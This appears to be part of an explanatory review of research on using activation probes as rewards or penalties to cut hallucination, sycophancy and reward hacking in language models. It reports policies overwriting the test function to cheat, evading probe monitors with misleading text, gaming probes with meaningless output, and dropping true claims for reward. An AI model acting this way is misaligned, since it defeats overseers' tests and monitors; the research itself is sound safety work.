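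Comparing the two systems that insert a single sampled correction best isolates the effect of training, which raises the reduction from 31% to 57%. Choosing the best of 32 adds only about one percentage point.

Prasad and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma directly on the examples that had trained the reward probes, a comparison missing from Macijauskas's dissertation. This reduced hallucinations by 39% with inserted corrections and by 10% with separate ones, but it did not improve the model's ordinary answers. The result comes from one training run, but it suggests that reinforcement learning with the probes taught the policy something it didn't learn by copying the labelled examples.

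### Whether the answers really became more truthful

Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the final answers using the same prompts and search tools that had produced the probes' training labels. Any consistent error by Gemini could therefore pass to the probes and then to the policy, and Gemini would mark it as correct in the final test. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are consistent with each other by design. They checked more than 500 random examples by hand, which reduces the concern, but their account of the audit gives no error rate.

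The policy's ordinary answers contained 63.4 claims on average, compared with 63.6 for the original model. With inserted corrections, the number fell to about 59, a drop of 7%, but false claims fell by much more, so the policy did not simply make fewer claims. The claims may have become vaguer, which a count doesn't measure. In one correction that Gemini accepted, the policy replaced an invented traffic accident with a general statement about the causes of blood loss, which is more truthful but less specific.

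The policy did learn one clearly undesirable habit, which was to stop defending true claims that the classification probe wrongly flagged. The original model defended these claims about 37% of the time, and the trained policy almost never did. This happened because maintaining a claim always earned a reward of 0, and the reward probes were trained only on passages about false claims, so the policy could earn more by abandoning a true claim than by defending it. The 58% figure already subtracts this harm, which is modest because 85% of the probe's flags were correct.

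Some retractions also went too far. In an answer about the US tax case *Eisner v. Macomber*, the policy invented a businessman called Sigmund Eisner, then retracted that claim but also questioned whether the case existed, although it is a well-known Supreme Court decision. In about 3% of answers, a bad correction near the start disrupted the rest, and the policy kept discussing a topic and then denying any knowledge of it.

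Detection is the larger limit on the system. In the full system, the classification probe caught 56% of the false claims and the policy mishandled 42% of those, so about two thirds of the false claims remaining in the answers had no successful correction or retraction.

### What the KL penalty contributed

Training included a KL penalty with β = 0.02, and the current policy replaced the reference model once, after 192 steps. Prasad and colleagues did not vary the penalty or train without it, so their results don't show whether the penalty prevented reward hacking.

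The penalty was probably too weak to do this by itself. Rewards ranged from −0.2 to 0.95, so the mean reward could rise by at most 1.15. If the penalty applied to each whole passage, the earlier limit of (gain in mean score)/β would allow a divergence of up to 57.5 nats before the reset, enough to replace almost any text with any other.

The policy actually moved much less per token. In its ordinary answers, it diverged from the original model by an average of 0.015 nats per token within supported claims and 0.019 within unsupported ones. Over 1,000 such tokens, that adds up to 15 to 19 nats. The larger shift on unsupported claims fits the aim of the training, though the paper notes that it varied widely between runs.

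Other parts of the design may explain the result better. The probes learned from about 630,000 graded passages, all of which the original model wrote for the same task. The policy also had to write short passages that passed several separate checks, which made it harder to earn reward with the kind of malformed answers that scored well in Macijauskas's experiments.

Some evidence suggests that the reward probes remain useful under strong selection. When Prasad and colleagues used them to choose among passages from the original model, the share of flagged false claims that the model resolved rose from 17% with one sample to 34% with 256, and had not levelled off. Selecting from 256 samples gives a KL divergence from the original model of at most ln 256, or about 5.5 nats. When Gemma rated its own passages instead, 256 samples raised the share only to 22%. In an earlier version of the project,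 training on Gemma's ratings had made the policy hallucinate more.

### How much the probes save

The estimate that probes cost a ninetieth as much as fact-checking is based on the cost of computing rewards over the first 300 steps. At 32,768 passages per step and $35 per thousand web searches, fact-checking with Gemini would have cost at least $344,064. Running the probes and the other checks cost $3,818 in computing time. The company's announcement puts the cost of the whole training run lower, at roughly $2,500, without explaining the difference.

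Neither figure for the probes includes the cost of labelling their training data. Gemini checked almost 5 million claims twice, in about 1 million requests of ten claims each, and then graded about 660,000 passages. If each request involved one search at the same price, the labels cost about $58,000. The total saving for this run would then be closer to sixfold than ninetyfold. But developers pay for the labels only once, so the saving grows if they can reuse the probes.

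### Penalising sycophancy and cheating

A probe can also detect an unwanted behaviour and reduce a reward that comes from somewhere else. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, did this for sycophancy. They fitted a linear probe to the activations of a reward model, using about 400 examples, and changed the reward to

new reward = original reward − λ · sycophancy score

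They set λ so that the sycophancy term varied 75% as much as the original reward. They then generated up to 32 comments on each of 300 poems and kept the comment with the highest reward. To measure sycophancy, they told the model that the user liked or disliked the poem and compared how positive its comments were. As the number of samples grew, selecting by the original reward made the comments more sycophantic, while selecting by the combined reward made them less so. With a second reward model, the original reward already reduced sycophancy, and adding the probe reduced it further.

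The experiment provides little evidence about false statements. The training examples for poems contrasted comments that shared the user's view with neutral ones, so the probe may simply favour a neutral tone, and the test also measured tone. Papadatos and Freedman did not train a policy either, so no model could adapt to the probe over many updates.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tested penalties in full training runs. The main task was programming, with a loophole that let Qwen3-4B overwrite the function that tested its code. This cheating is only indirectly related to truthfulness, but it shows how a policy responds to an imperfect probe.

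The developer can penalise a flagged response or screen it out (exclude it from the update). Suppose the policy writes four responses to a problem. Two cheat and earn 3.5 each, and the probe catches one of them. The other two are honest failures and earn 0.5 each. If a penalty reduces the caught response's reward to 0, the rewards relative to the group average are as follows.

| Method | Uncaught cheat | Caught cheat | Each honest failure |
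|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | +2.0 | no effect | −1.0 |
| Penalty | +2.4 | −1.1 | −0.6 |

With the penalty, training reinforces cheating less overall, because the caught response now counts against it. But the penalty also widens the gap in reward between caught and uncaught cheating, which strengthens the incentive to learn what the probe misses. This fits Wong and colleagues' finding that monitors which give the policy a stronger training signal suppress cheating better, but that policies evade them more often.

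An early comparison with the same loophole favoured penalties over screening. A linear probe used as a penalty prevented cheating in all three training runs, although it classified only about 80% of responses correctly. The same probe used for screening failed in one of three runs. Even screening with perfect knowledge of which responses cheated left a little cheating, because the policy could still learn from responses that solved the problem but also overwrote the test. However, screening preserved about 2 percentage points more programming ability at equal accuracy.

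The penalty worked less well when Wong and colleagues later ran ten longer training runs with a different probe, trained on other datasets. Most of the penalised policies learned to cheat. Simulated monitors with random errors did at least as well as the real ones, even when they were right only 70% of the time. Random errors, like random expert checks, give the policy no pattern to exploit.

Another task from Wong and colleagues is closer to Goodfire's. The policy writes biographies and earns reward for the number of facts, the share that are true and the quality of the writing, so it can increase its reward by inventing facts. They used their findings to design better monitors for this task and a medical one. Some of these monitors reduced reward hacking to its level before training.

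### Whether freezing the probe keeps it reliable

The way a developer connects the probe to training determines how the policy can raise its score.

| What the probe reads | How training can change the score |
|---|---|
| A frozen copy of the model | Through the text |
| The policy's own activations, with the score used only as a reward | Through the text, and through changes in the policy's representations that happen to earn reward |
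| The policy's own activations, with gradients passing through the score | Through the text, and by directly pushing the representations to change |

Prasad and colleagues argue that using the frozen copy also keeps the probe useful as a monitor, because the policy gets no reward for representing a claim differently and learns to write better text instead. Their results support this. When they chose the best of 32 passages from the trained policy, the policy resolved about 55% of flagged false claims, whether the reward probes read the frozen model or the policy itself. The classification probe, which never supplied a reward, caught about 61% of false claims in the policy's ordinary answers after training, compared with 62% before.

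The test of the reward probes depends only on how they rank passages, and a probe can still rank well after its threshold stops working. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) gives an example from reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, which can teach a model to bluff. A probe fitted to the original model distinguished problems with derivable answers from those without. In ten runs that collapsed, it still ranked the problems well, with AUROCs between 0.92 and 0.99. But its average scores for the underivable problems had become positive, which was supposed to mean that the answer could be derived. A developer who relies on a probe fitted before training should therefore recheck its threshold afterwards.

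The main objection to Goodfire's argument is that freezing the model only stops training from changing its activations. A false sentence will still earn a high reward if the frozen model represents it as true. Macijauskas's probe also read a fixed model, and GPT-2 XL still learned to raise the probe's score with meaningless text.

Wong and colleagues could measure both kinds of evasion because their probes read the policy's own activations during training. They also ran the policy's responses through the original model to test whether the text alone was enough to cause a probe error. In every run with a probe penalty, the policy first learned to cheat by writing responses that the probe misclassified even on the original model. Its representations shifted later, after cheating had become common. Reading activations from a frozen copy of the model would have prevented this shift but not the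 earlier cheating.

Better training data helped prevent cheating but did not always stop the probe's scores from drifting. Wong and colleagues trained another probe on responses from three runs in which the policy had learned to cheat, and it suppressed cheating in new runs. The probe's scores did not drift when the new runs used the same random seeds, and so the same order of training problems. With other seeds, they drifted about as much as with the original probe, even though the policy did not learn to cheat. A developer could then see good behaviour and not notice that the probe had become less reliable.

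Later work from Goodfire, *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, also favours freezing. Rewards from a frozen copy produced less harmful policies than rewards from continually updated probes, at the same level of usefulness, and left harmfulness easier to detect afterwards. Letting gradients pass through a probe's score made the original probe much less reliable, though a newly fitted one usually worked. However, these comparisons don't show that a frozen probe is hard to fool with text.

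Prasad and colleagues partly accept the objection. They found that the policy could learn the intended behaviour more easily than it could evade the probe, but say this could change with further training. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in whether the objection holds, because it presents the method as the first result of its programme for guiding training with interpretability.

Independent commenters have debated the general approach but have not repeated the experiment. The forum discussion *goodfire and training on interpretability* opens with the concern that optimising against any interpretability method eventually makes it less useful. Some critics would keep such methods out of training altogether, so that auditors have a test the model has never been trained to pass.

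*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, a post by a researcher who has worked on such methods, replies that all training optimises a proxy and that only experiments can show which proxies are safe. The post argues that a probe can work even if it can be fooled, as long as behaving well is an easier way to earn the reward than fooling it. Its author worries more about refitting the probe regularly during training, because this could remove every representation that a simple probe can read. The post leaves open whether a new probe would still work after training against a frozen one, and commenters object that developers may adopt the method before anyone knows.

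### Whether developers train their models on probes

The same post predicts that leading developers won't train their main models on internal activations soon, because changing their training systems would be difficult and they would do it only if they expected a large benefit. Commenters disagree about the difficulty. One estimates that adding a probe to the reward would take a few days. Another points out that a typical reward model is already a linear probe on a language model's last layer, so the step from current practice may be small.

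Developers would most naturally disclose such training in a system card, the report they publish with a new model. According to the post, Anthropic had only recently begun to mention interpretability in its system cards, and the author considered those uses experimental. They were for evaluating finished models, not for using a probe's score as a reward. Whether any developer's 2026 system card reports training on activation probes still needs to be checked.
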